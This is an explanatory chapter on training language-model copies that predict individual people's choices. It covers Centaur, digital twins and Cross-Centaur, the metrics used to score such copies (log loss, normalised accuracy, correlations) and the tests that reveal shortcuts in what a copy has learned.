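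They also tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could reproduce a driver who tends to overlook ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, add noise, and change the discount rate. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original crossed about equally often. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem allows any planner, while this test required one that was optimal apart from noise and discounting and let the reward change in only a few ways.

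For a more realistic test, the researchers picked ten scenes from a dataset of real traffic published by the self-driving company Waymo. The other vehicles' paths were real, but the researchers inferred biases only from simulated driving. A trained driving program controlled one car and could see only one other vehicle, which the model selected according to three biases about position and movement. The estimates tracked the true biases of 215 simulated drivers. About 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough, but these drivers followed the model exactly, and estimating real drivers' biases may take far more.

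The method assumes the analyst knows the reward, the list of biases is complete, and the driver's selection stays fixed during each nine-second drive. The assumption about the reward matters most for separating biases from wants. If a man sees a patch of ice and drives over it because he is in a hurry, an analyst using the model will conclude that he overlooked it. An eye tracker could show whether he looked at the ice, though people sometimes look at things without taking them in. A better check would be to warn him about the ice on some drives but not on others. If he avoids it only when warned, he probably overlooked it on the other drives. If he drives over it either way, he may be willing to take the risk.

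## Training a copy that predicts the person's choices

An analyst who only wants to predict a person's next choice can train a copy on a record of the person's choices, without modeling the utility function, the biases or the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not prevent this, because the copy only has to match the person's policy. It is harder to find out how well the copy predicts, and how much of its success comes from information about this person rather than knowledge of people in general.

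### Training and log loss

Suppose the copy is a neural network that takes in the amounts and probabilities in a choice and returns the probability that the person will pick each option. A woman chooses $40 over a gamble, and the network had given the $40 a probability of 60 percent. Training changes the network's parameters slightly to raise that probability, then does the same for each of her other recorded choices. This is maximum likelihood fitting again, applied to the network's unnamed parameters.

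The usual score is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the copy gave to the option the person chose. The network gave the woman's choice 60 percent, so the log loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. It would have been 0.11 at 90 percent and 2.30 at 10 percent. Researchers average log loss over many choices, and lower is better. Guessing with equal probabilities scores 0.693 per choice when there are two options and 1.10 when there are three, so scores from tasks with different numbers of options are not comparable.

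A few hundred choices are too few to train a large network from scratch, so researchers often start with a language model, a network that has already learned to predict the next word in large amounts of text. They write out the experiment as a transcript with a word for each of the person's choices, so the model predicts a choice by predicting that word. They then continue training the model on these transcripts, which is called fine-tuning. Binz and Schulz found in *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023) that fine-tuned models predicted people's choices better than traditional cognitive models in two areas of decision-making.

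### The ceiling set by inconsistency

A copy can't predict perfectly if the person is inconsistent. Suppose a man picks option A over option B 80 percent of the time, and each pick is independent of the others. No copy can expect to be right more often than by always predicting A, which is right 80 percent of the time. The lowest possible average log loss is 0.50, which a copy achieves by giving A a probability of 80 percent. A copy that gives A 99 percent is also right 80 percent of the time, but its average log loss is 0.93, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option 50 percent, because its loss is 4.6 each time the man picks B.

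Many studies allow for inconsistency by asking people the same questions twice and dividing the copy's accuracy by the share of answers that agree. The result is normalised accuracy, which some studies call relative accuracy. The man who picks A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time gives the same answer in both sessions with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The copy that always predicts A is right 80 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68 = 118 percent.

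A normalised accuracy of 100 percent therefore means that the copy predicts the man's answers as well as his own earlier answers do, and a copy can score higher. With two options, the figure can reach 121 percent, when the copy always predicts an option that the person picks 71 percent of the time. If the man picks A at random 80 percent of the time, a copy that does the same reproduces his policy exactly but matches only 68 percent of his picks. A copy that always predicts A scores higher on accuracy, matching 80 percent, although it shows none of his variability.

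The 80 percent limit also depends on the choices being independent. If the man keeps repeating a pattern of eight A's followed by two B's, a copy that receives his earlier choices can be right every time.

### Centaur

The best-known copy of this kind is Centaur, which is based on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, about 178 each. Some participants chose between gambles, while others learned which of several options paid best, sorted objects into categories or did memory tasks. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, and the researchers computed the loss only on the words that stood for the participant's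 responses.

Training left Llama's parameters unchanged and adjusted only small additions called low-rank adapters. A layer of the model multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W. The adapter changes the output from XW to XW + αXL₁L₂, where L₁ has only eight columns, L₂ has only eight rows and α scales the addition. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together hold 128,000. Across the whole model, the adapters' parameters equaled 0.15 percent of the original parameter count. Training took about five days on one processor. It went through the data only once because longer training led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data more closely but predicts new data less well.

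In each experiment, the researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the log loss per response.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
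| A known kind of task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new people, the improvement from 0.58 to 0.44 means the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual response rose from about 56 to 64 percent (e^−0.58 and e^−0.44). The new story replaced the spaceships in the training data with magic carpets. The reasoning problems came from the Law School Admission Test, whose questions usually have five answers. Guessing evenly among five answers gives a score of 1.61, so it is hard to tell how good 1.65 is without a guessing baseline for the same responses.

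Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one experiment, but the results in the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), show two exceptions, a task about exploring unfamiliar options and one about judging grammar. On choices13k, a large set of choices between gambles, the preprint reports a log loss of 0.427 for Centaur, 0.534 for Llama and 0.656 for prospect theory, which is barely better than a coin flip.

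That result is less damaging to prospect theory than it looks. The researchers fitted one set of parameters to everyone in the training data, so their version of the theory could not represent some people as more cautious than others. Centaur received each participant's earlier choices in the session and could adjust its predictions to that person. The researchers also made the weighting function a straight line, where Tversky and Kahneman had estimated a curve.

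The preprint also tests how much those earlier choices help. For choices13k and an experiment on delayed payments, the researchers used people's inconsistency to estimate a ceiling on how well any model could predict their choices, and Centaur exceeded it. It could do so because the estimate ignored patterns that run from one choice to the next. When Centaur predicted each choice without seeing the earlier ones, it only matched the cognitive models and reached about half of the estimated ceiling. Its lead over the cognitive models on these two tasks therefore came from the earlier choices. Those choices may have revealed how the person differs from others, or only a habit that most people share, such as repeating the previous choice.

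Other researchers dispute what such scores say about human cognition, but as a prediction of how people behave in experiments, Centaur's results are strong.

### Base models and assistants

The choice of language model matters even before any fine-tuning on human choices. Training on text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then post-train it to be an assistant that follows instructions or reasons step by step. Most studies that use language models in place of human participants use these assistants because they are easy to obtain and prompt.

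*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. The base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These gaps are small, but they have grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

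The researchers found that overconfidence could not fully explain why assistants did worse than base models. An assistant that is too sure of its top answer, like the copy that gave A 99 percent, would have a higher log loss but would be no less accurate. The gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where human answers often depend on heuristics and biases. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn these patterns from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

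Further training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) on tasks outside its training data. Someone who wants a copy of a person should therefore start from a base model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) did this with fourteen base models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on Psych-101.

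### People in general and one person

A model can predict people's answers well without distinguishing one person from another. Suppose three survey questions use a scale from 1 to 7, and the average answers are 2, 4 and 6. If a model predicts these averages for everyone, its predictions for a woman who answers 1, 5 and 6 have a correlation of 0.94 with her answers. But the model can't tell us who gave high answers to a particular question and who gave low ones, because it predicts the same answer for everyone.

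Results about groups are weak evidence about individuals. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron to measure psychological traits, predict individuals' behaviour and match the spread of answers in a population. In simulated social science experiments, it reduced the error in estimated effects by 82 to 94 percent. That would be useful to someone planning a study, but an effect is a difference between group averages, and a model could estimate it correctly without being able to tell the people within each group apart.

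To predict one person better than people in general, a copy needs information about that person. This information can come from past choices in the prompt, fine-tuning, a profile, or an interview.

A person's past choices are the most direct evidence of how they choose, and a model can use them in its prompt without being trained on them. However, the prompt can hold only so many. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, models limited to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) lost 2.5 percent of the trials in Psych-101, while one limited to 4,096 lost 39.6 percent. A model may also fail to use the choices in its prompt, which is one reason to train it on many examples that pair people's earlier choices with their later ones.

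Fine-tuning stores information in the model's parameters, so the length of the prompt no longer limits how much information the model can use. But a model can easily overfit one person's few hundred choices, and the fine-tuned models discussed here all learned from many people at once. They mainly learned to turn evidence about a person into a prediction, and that evidence still came from the prompt.

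A model can be given a description of the person, such as a profile or an interview, instead of the person's choices. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to the prompt where available. Depending on the model, this made individual predictions between 0.02 standard deviations worse and 0.02 better. It made little difference even in studies of children and adolescents, where behaviour does change with age.

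A richer personality profile may improve predictions if the model is fine-tuned to use it. In *Decoding the Human Factor*, Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model to predict people's answers to questions about conflicts, risks and other dilemmas, most with five options. With the "Big Five" personality traits in the prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42 to 48 percent. With 20 traits, the fine-tuned model reached 62 percent, and increasing the number to 74 brought no further gain. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose assistant without this fine-tuning, started at 46 percent and hardly improved with more traits.

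Part of this gain may come from overlap between the people in the training and test data. The researchers held back a quarter of the scenarios for testing, but not a separate group of people, so the same person could appear in both sets. Twenty trait scores are nearly enough to identify someone, so the model could have learned how the person with those scores tends to answer, without learning what the traits imply for anyone else. The developer ran the evaluation itself, on proprietary data from volunteers, so outsiders can't easily check.

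### Carrying tendencies from one task to another

A copy of a person should be able to use what the person did in one situation to predict what the person will do in another. Psych-101 couldn't teach Centaur to do this, because it does not link the same participant across experiments. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected data that do. Each of 601 people completed tasks from two of four categories:

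- bandit tasks, in which they learned which option paid best
- tradeoff tasks, such as choosing between gambles or between earlier and later payments
- structure tasks, such as classifying objects
- social tasks, such as dividing money with someone else.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Psych-101, as a smaller stand-in for Centaur. They then trained it further on pairs of tasks by the same person, which produced Cross-Centaur. The prompt described a source task, the person's choices in it and a target task, and the model had to predict the person's choices in the target task. They tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data.

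The researchers tested whether Cross-Centaur used the person's own tendencies by replacing the person's source choices with someone else's or leaving out the source task. The table gives the log loss for the target task.

| Target task | Person's own source choices | Another person's | No source task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Tradeoff | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
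| Social | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The person's own choices gave the best predictions in every category. The gain over another person's choices was largest for tradeoff tasks, at 0.068, so the model gave the person's actual choices about 7 percent more probability (e^0.068 = 1.07). The gain was only 0.006 for structure tasks. Another person's choices were also better than none, probably because they still show how people behave in such tasks. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would therefore mistakenly attribute all of the improvement to knowledge of the individual.

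In all three conditions, the model also received the person's earlier choices in the target task, so the gains measure what the source task adds to those choices. The gains might be larger at the start of a new task, when the model has few earlier choices from that task.

Cross-Centaur was less successful with tasks that were missing from its second round of training. Compared with the model trained only on Psych-101, its log loss was lower in nine of the twelve tasks, usually by a small amount, and higher in three. In one of the three, a choice between gambles, the loss rose from 0.505 to 0.520. Asano and colleagues also found that the model's predictions of how well individuals would do in a bandit task varied less than their actual performance.

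The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to read a person's tendencies from Cross-Centaur's internal activity. When the source and target were different tradeoff tasks, the probes were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the model trained only on Psych-101. When the source came from another category, the figures were 48 and 44 percent. Some of a person's attitude to risk or delay seems to carry over between similar tasks, but much less does between dissimilar ones. This fits the third section's finding that measures of risk-taking agree poorly with one another.

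### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed information about a real person and answers questions in that person's place. One early test, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins from transcripts of two-hour interviews. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that these twins had a normalised accuracy of 85 percent on a well-known social survey. The data are not public, so nobody outside the project can check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

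*Twin-2K-500* (2025) provided a public alternative, with answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions, including 16 experiments on heuristics and biases. Peng and colleagues report that twins built from these answers were 72 percent accurate on held-out questions, or 88 percent when normalised, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82 percent of the time.

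Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article. To create each person's twin, they put that person's earlier answers into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then gave the twin the same new questions. Their measure of accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. For each outcome, they also computed the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers across all participants.

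| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twin had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The difference between the twin and the model with no information was not statistically significant. Normalising would make it even harder to see how little the twin improves on these baselines. If people's agreement with themselves were 82 percent on the new questions too, the normalised accuracy would be 91 percent for the full twin, 90 percent for the model with no information and 77 percent for random answers.

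The correlations show a clearer benefit from the 500 answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are wrong by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair correctly shows who feels less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. The model with no information had a small correlation because some participants received different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.

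*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that inconsistent answers also limit how high correlations can be. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.5, even a perfect measure of what is stable about them would correlate with their answers at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. On that assumption, a twin with a correlation of 0.2 captures 0.2² / 0.5 = 8 percent of the stable differences between people. Noisy answers are therefore part of the reason the correlations are low, but probably not the main reason.

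Early reports gave a much higher correlation for the interview-based twins because the developers computed it across questions for each person. As the example with averages of 2, 4 and 6 showed, a model can score well on that measure while predicting the same answers for everyone. Both numbers are correct, but only a correlation across people tests whether the twins' predictions capture how people differ.

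Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the 500 answers, as well as newer models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None did clearly better. GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off gave the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.232. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because the question format was unlike its training data. These results apply to the models and prompts tested, and a model trained to use such answers might do better.

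The twins' errors matter for learning about biases. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were on average closer to those of the model given no information than to those of the real people. Their answers also showed more knowledge and better reasoning than people's. For example, they did not show the attraction effect, in which adding an option clearly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular.

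The twins did show a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, on a question from a famous study, but not on a new question designed to test the same effect. The famous study was probably in the model's training text. A twin's textbook bias on a textbook question is therefore poor evidence that the person has that bias.

### Which baselines to demand

A single score for a copy is almost impossible to interpret. The following comparisons make it clear where the score comes from.

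| Baseline | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Guessing among the options | Whether the copy predicts anything at all |
| The person's most frequent choice, or the previous choice again | Whether a simple habit accounts for the score |
| The same model with no information about the person | How much comes from knowledge of people in general |
| The same model with only demographic facts | How much comes from the groups the person belongs to |
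| The same model with another person's record | Whether the record helps because it is this person's |
| Prospect theory or a heuristic, fitted to this person | Whether a large model is needed |
| The person's own answers on another day | How much inconsistency limits the score |

None of the studies above reports all of these comparisons. The test of Centaur did not include cognitive models fitted to each individual, and Yellin and colleagues report no comparison with a model given another person's traits. Peng and colleagues include comparisons with guessing, no information and demographics, but it would have been useful to also compare the twins with a standard statistical model fitted to the same 500 answers.

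The analyst also has to test the baseline and the copy on the same held-out choices, which should match the copy's intended use. A random tenth of a man's choices will include many that he made within minutes of choices in the training data, in the same mood and on similar questions. That is a fair test of a copy that fills gaps in his record. If the copy will predict his choices next month, the analyst should hold back his latest sessions instead. If it will predict his choices about insurance from his choices about gambles, the analyst should hold back all his insurance choices.

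Accuracy is also imprecise when few choices are held out. If the copy is right on 82 of 100 choices and the rule "always A" is right on 80, the difference could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of an accuracy near 80 percent is 4 points with 100 choices. With 1,600 choices it falls to 1 point, but few people will answer that many questions about gambles. For one person, log loss is therefore often the better measure. It can distinguish a copy that assigns 80 percent probability to the person's choices from one that assigns 60 percent, even if the two copies make the same prediction for every choice.

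## Testing what an accurate copy has learned

A copy can predict a person's held-out choices very well without having learned what the person responds to. Many procedures give the same answers in the situations a researcher recorded, as Hoffman's formulas did for positive scores, and the held-out choices usually come from the same kinds of situation. When choices are made in a sequence, a copy can also score well by ignoring the task and using the person's earlier choices to predict later ones, because people tend to repeat themselves.

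### A copy that repeats the last choice

Suppose a man plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. Machine A pays out 80 percent of the time and machine B 20 percent, but after round 50 the chances swap without warning. He plays A through round 55, when he has lost often enough to change his mind, and then plays B to the end. A copy that always predicts he will repeat his last choice is wrong only in round 56, so it correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first without using any information about the payouts.

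If the copy plays by itself, it repeats its first choice for all 100 rounds and wins 50 times on average, whichever machine it starts with. The man wins 77 times on average. The copy got only one of his choices wrong, and that choice showed how he responds to losing.

Shortcuts like this are much harder to spot in a large network. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. Fine-tuning adjusted only about ten parameters per choice, but we can't tell from either number which regularities the network uses. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a model works like a person because it behaves like one.

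To find out whether an accurate copy has learned the person's way of choosing or a shortcut, a researcher has to test it in situations where the two lead to different choices.

### Taking the task away

If a copy relies on the task description, it should predict less accurately when its input no longer describes the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had outperformed the specialised cognitive models by the widest margin. In one of them, participants saw trees that differed in leafiness and branchiness, and learned by trial and error which kinds to plant in each of two gardens. Centaur normally received the instructions, followed by a record of each tree, the key the participant pressed and the resulting points. Liu and Ding altered this text in three ways.

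| Text given to Centaur | Tasks in which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
| Instructions and record | 4 of 4 |
| Record only | 4 of 4 |
| Record, with a false instruction always to press J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys that the participant pressed | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate. The last row is the best evidence for this, because when the input is only a string of letters, any success must come from patterns in the string.

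The other two conditions are weaker tests. The record shows that the participant "would have gotten 50 points" for planting a tree, so a human reader could work out much of the task without instructions. A model meant only to predict the participants would do well to ignore the false instruction, since they had never seen it and their records showed them pressing both keys. Centaur's lead was also largest in these four tasks, so its predictions could get much worse and still be better than those of the cognitive models.

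In all four tasks, Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using the task information as well as the sequence. Liu and Ding acknowledge this, but suggest that the original text may have helped partly because it resembled the training data. They also write that their results do not invalidate the general approach. Centaur's developers had not answered questions about the study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

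Xie and Zhu had already made a similar argument in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They varied the task information and the history of choices separately. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the input contained no task information, but it underperformed in other tasks when the history was missing. This agrees with the developers' finding, mentioned in the previous section, that Centaur only matched the cognitive models on two tasks when it could not see earlier choices.

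Xie and Zhu call this a shortcut, but people do repeat their choices, so a copy that has learned this pattern has learned something true about them. It still may not have learned how they weigh their options, and its predictions will be less accurate whenever habit is a poor guide to what they choose.

An analyst with one woman's record of gambles can run a gentler version of the test by leaving her choices in place and shuffling the payoffs and probabilities among the questions, including those the copy has to predict. The text still looks normal. Suppose guessing gives a log loss of 0.69, and the copy scores 0.45 on the true record and 0.48 on the shuffled one. The copy then keeps 0.21 of its 0.24 improvement over guessing without correct information about the gambles. That part must come from her habits, such as repeating a choice or favouring the option on the left.

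### Letting the copy play alone

In an open-loop simulation, the copy makes a whole sequence of choices, given only its own earlier choices and their results. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur this way in three tasks to test whether it could replace participants in trial runs of experiments.

The first task used the two slot machines whose chances of winning swap after round 50. The choices to predict came from a simulated learner rather than people. The learner keeps an estimate of what each machine is worth and moves it halfway towards each new result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For example, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a win, then falls to 0.375 if a loss follows. The learner usually picks the machine with the higher estimate.

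Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played alone, it shifted only weakly away from the first machine after the swap. In some of its 32 runs it stayed with that machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's play looked more like the learner's, so choosing between the models by predictive accuracy would have selected the worse simulator.

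The second task, the horizon task, also has two machines. The experimenter dictates participants' first four choices, and participants then make either one or six free choices. Trying the less familiar machine is worthwhile only if they can use what they learn in later rounds, so people do it more when they have six free choices. They also pick the better machine more often as the rounds go by. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised learning model did, though the test covered only six participants. When Centaur played the task itself, the number of free choices did not affect it as it affects people, and it did not improve over the rounds as much as people do.

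Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and reached a more favourable conclusion. Centaur averaged 54.12 points per choice and people averaged 52.78, a difference that was within a 3-point margin in a statistical test. Centaur also explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did.

These results can both be right because they measure different things. One player might try both machines in the first two free rounds and then always pick the better one, while another picks the better one equally often but in random rounds. They would earn the same on average, but only the first player's choices would improve. Similarly, a copy may explore as much as people do overall without exploring more when it has more rounds left. The test would also have missed fairly large differences, because the margin of 3 points was slightly larger than the standard deviation among the participants.

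Binz and colleagues' simulation of a second task is harder to explain as mere repetition. In this "two-step" task, a player picks one of two spaceships, and each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. Suppose a ship makes an unusual trip and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will take the same ship again. A player who thinks about the routes will take the other ship, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. Some of Centaur's runs followed the first pattern, some the second and some a mixture, as people's sessions did.

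Namazova and colleagues' last task was a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on. Players match cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out from feedback which of these is the current rule. A specialised model with four parameters did better than Centaur at prediction and simulation. Centaur made substantially more errors than people, both by sticking to a rule after negative feedback and by abandoning one after positive feedback.

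Open-loop runs can reveal errors that don't show up in next-choice predictions, because each odd choice the copy makes feeds into its next one. To test a copy of one man, an analyst should run it many times, since his single session shows only one way he might have played. If he switched machines 5 rounds after the swap and nearly all of the copy's runs switch after 3 to 10 rounds, the copy passes on that measure. Passing would not prove that he keeps running estimates as the simulated learner does, because other procedures also lead to a switch within a few rounds.

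### Changing the situation

A harder test is to change something that should change the person's choice and see whether the copy's choice changes too. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) recounts how the cognitive psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that claims about deep networks need "severe testing". A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. They were writing about networks that recognise objects as well as people do. Many researchers took this performance as evidence that the networks learn to recognise objects in a similar way to people.

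According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a *Science* news article, Bowers and his colleagues later tested Centaur and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people can commonly remember about seven. They also got it to respond in a "superhuman" 1 millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that such results are possible because the most basic limits of human cognition do not constrain the model.

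The memory result is informative because Centaur's training data included experiments on remembering digits. People forget digits they can no longer see, but the model still has them in its prompt. The reaction time is harder to interpret, because a language model's processing time depends on the computer it runs on, and any reaction time it writes down is part of the text it generates. However, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it.

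*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to decisions under risk, using the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. Each payoff is twice the previous one but half as likely, so each adds $1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play.

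With randomness turned off, 25 of the 28 language models in the study also named a finite price, and the median was $20. The researchers then changed the game or the player's circumstances. The table compares the response they expected from people with what the models did, again with randomness off.

| Change | Expected from people | Models' prices |
|---|---|---|
| The game ends after 20 tosses at most | A price below the expected payoff of $21 | 25 of 28 offered the expected payoff |
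| The player has $10,000 and plays 100 times at the same price | More than for a single game, but less than the $100 per game that the player can afford | 15 of 28 offered the full $100 |
| The player has $100 or $10,000 | A moderately higher price with more money | 5 of 28 did this, and 13 offered nearly everything |
| The player is a farm-produce sorter, a nurse or an IT manager | A higher price with a higher income | 4 of 28 did this |

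The first row contains a contradiction. A game that stops after 20 tosses never pays more than the unlimited game, so it can't be worth more. Yet when the researchers allowed some randomness, the median price for the unlimited game was $10, and 26 of the 28 models offered the expected payoff of $21 for the shorter one. At least 12 models therefore offered about twice as much, or more, for the worse game. They may give a customary small number when the expected payoff is infinite and report the expected payoff when it is finite, but the study does not establish the cause.

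Telling the models to imagine being human made their responses a little more humanlike. Across the four changes, the number of humanlike responses rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 stayed in the same category as before. The pattern was similar in matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, where tuning lowered the prices more often than it made the response to the changes more humanlike.

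Huang and colleagues based their expectations about people on earlier research and did not ask a new group the same questions. Some people might also offer more for the shorter game, because they can work out what it is worth. The models were also general-purpose, not copies trained on anyone's choices. The results therefore show that a humanlike price is weak evidence that a model set it the way a person would, but we can't tell from them how Centaur or a copy of one person would respond.

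### Checking the cause of an effect

A copy may also reproduce a known bias for an unrelated reason. Suppose a copy correctly predicts that a man will refuse bets in which he could lose money. If the questions always listed "refuse" first, the copy may have learned only that he picks the first option. Swapping the order would show whether the copy predicts refusal or just the first option.

More generally, an analyst can remove the supposed cause of an effect while leaving the rest of the question alone, then introduce the cause in an unfamiliar form. For example, a copy may prefer Ellsberg's urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to the urn with an unknown mixture. If it does so because the odds are unknown, the preference should disappear when the question states that the other urn also holds 50 of each. It should reappear when the choice is between two bags of buttons, one with an even mixture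 and one with an unknown mixture. A copy that has only learned the standard answer to a famous puzzle may keep the preference in the first test and fail to show it in the second. The digital twins in the previous section had this problem with the default effect, which they showed on a well-known question but not on a new one.

The horizon task already provides such a check. People explore for various reasons, including boredom and carelessness, but only the wish to use the information later gives them a reason to explore more when six choices remain instead of one. Centaur did not show this difference in Namazova and colleagues' simulations, which suggests that any exploration it does is not aimed at using the information later.

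Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether a model with no special training could match Centaur's score. They gave five general-purpose language models a description of how rewards work in the two-step task and had them predict 300 human decisions. The models' log loss was close to the one reported for Centaur. If that holds up, a good score on this task is no evidence that a model has learned from human data how people plan. But the researchers had to estimate each probability by asking the same question 150 times, and they regard the comparison as descriptive. Centaur's score also covers 9,702 responses, and Llama without fine-tuning did clearly worse than Centaur on those.

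### Prediction and explanation

Some critics would object to Centaur even if it passed all these tests. Bowers compares it to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue one but works in a completely different way. Orr and colleagues argue that a theory of cognition must specify mechanisms that rule out some behaviour. For instance, no serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to retrieve as time passes. But Centaur's method could fit data from imaginary people with such memories just as well as data from real people. They conclude that the method leads towards "a unified model of behavior" without cognition.

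That is a good argument against treating a close fit to the training experiments as support for a theory. It is weaker against Centaur's results on new experiments, which the model could have failed. Orr and colleagues also note that nobody has given human participants the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads. Some of the differences between Centaur and people may therefore come from the translation into text, where the original experiment used pictures or time pressure.

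Da Pelo and colleagues tried to score how closely Centaur's mechanism matches theories of the two-step task. They gave it no credit for using the spaceships' routes to plan, reasoning that it computes each choice in a single pass through the network and has no explicit representation of where the ships usually go. A network could still represent this in its internal activity, so their judgment needs evidence from inside the model.

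Binz and colleagues defend Centaur mainly by citing its uses and how well it generalised to new kinds of experiment. Researchers could use it to find out which version of an experiment is likely to produce the largest effect or how many participants they need, and it has already helped the team build a simpler model that people can interpret. Binz and colleagues end the paper by calling for researchers to translate Centaur into a unified theory of cognition, so they do not claim that it is one yet. Orr and colleagues observe that the published version is more cautious about this than the preprint, and praise the dataset and the ease of use.

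Much of the dispute is therefore about what the copy is for. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, is very useful even though it does not model how proteins fold. A simulator of participants also would not need to explain anything, but it would have to behave like a participant. Their open-loop results are therefore a problem for Centaur's practical uses, while the clock comparison matters only to someone who wants to learn how people decide.

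### Reading a pass and a failure

Passing a test is stronger evidence when a copy that uses a shortcut would be likely to fail. Suppose an analyst considers it equally likely that a copy responds to payoffs or only repeats earlier choices. If a copy that responds to payoffs passes 90 percent of the time and one that repeats choices passes 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the copy responds to payoffs from 50 to 82 percent. If the copy that repeats choices would pass 80 percent of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 53 percent. When a person rarely switches, predicting the next choice is an easy test. An open-loop run with a change in the payouts is much harder, though passing it is evidence only against the shortcuts that would have failed.

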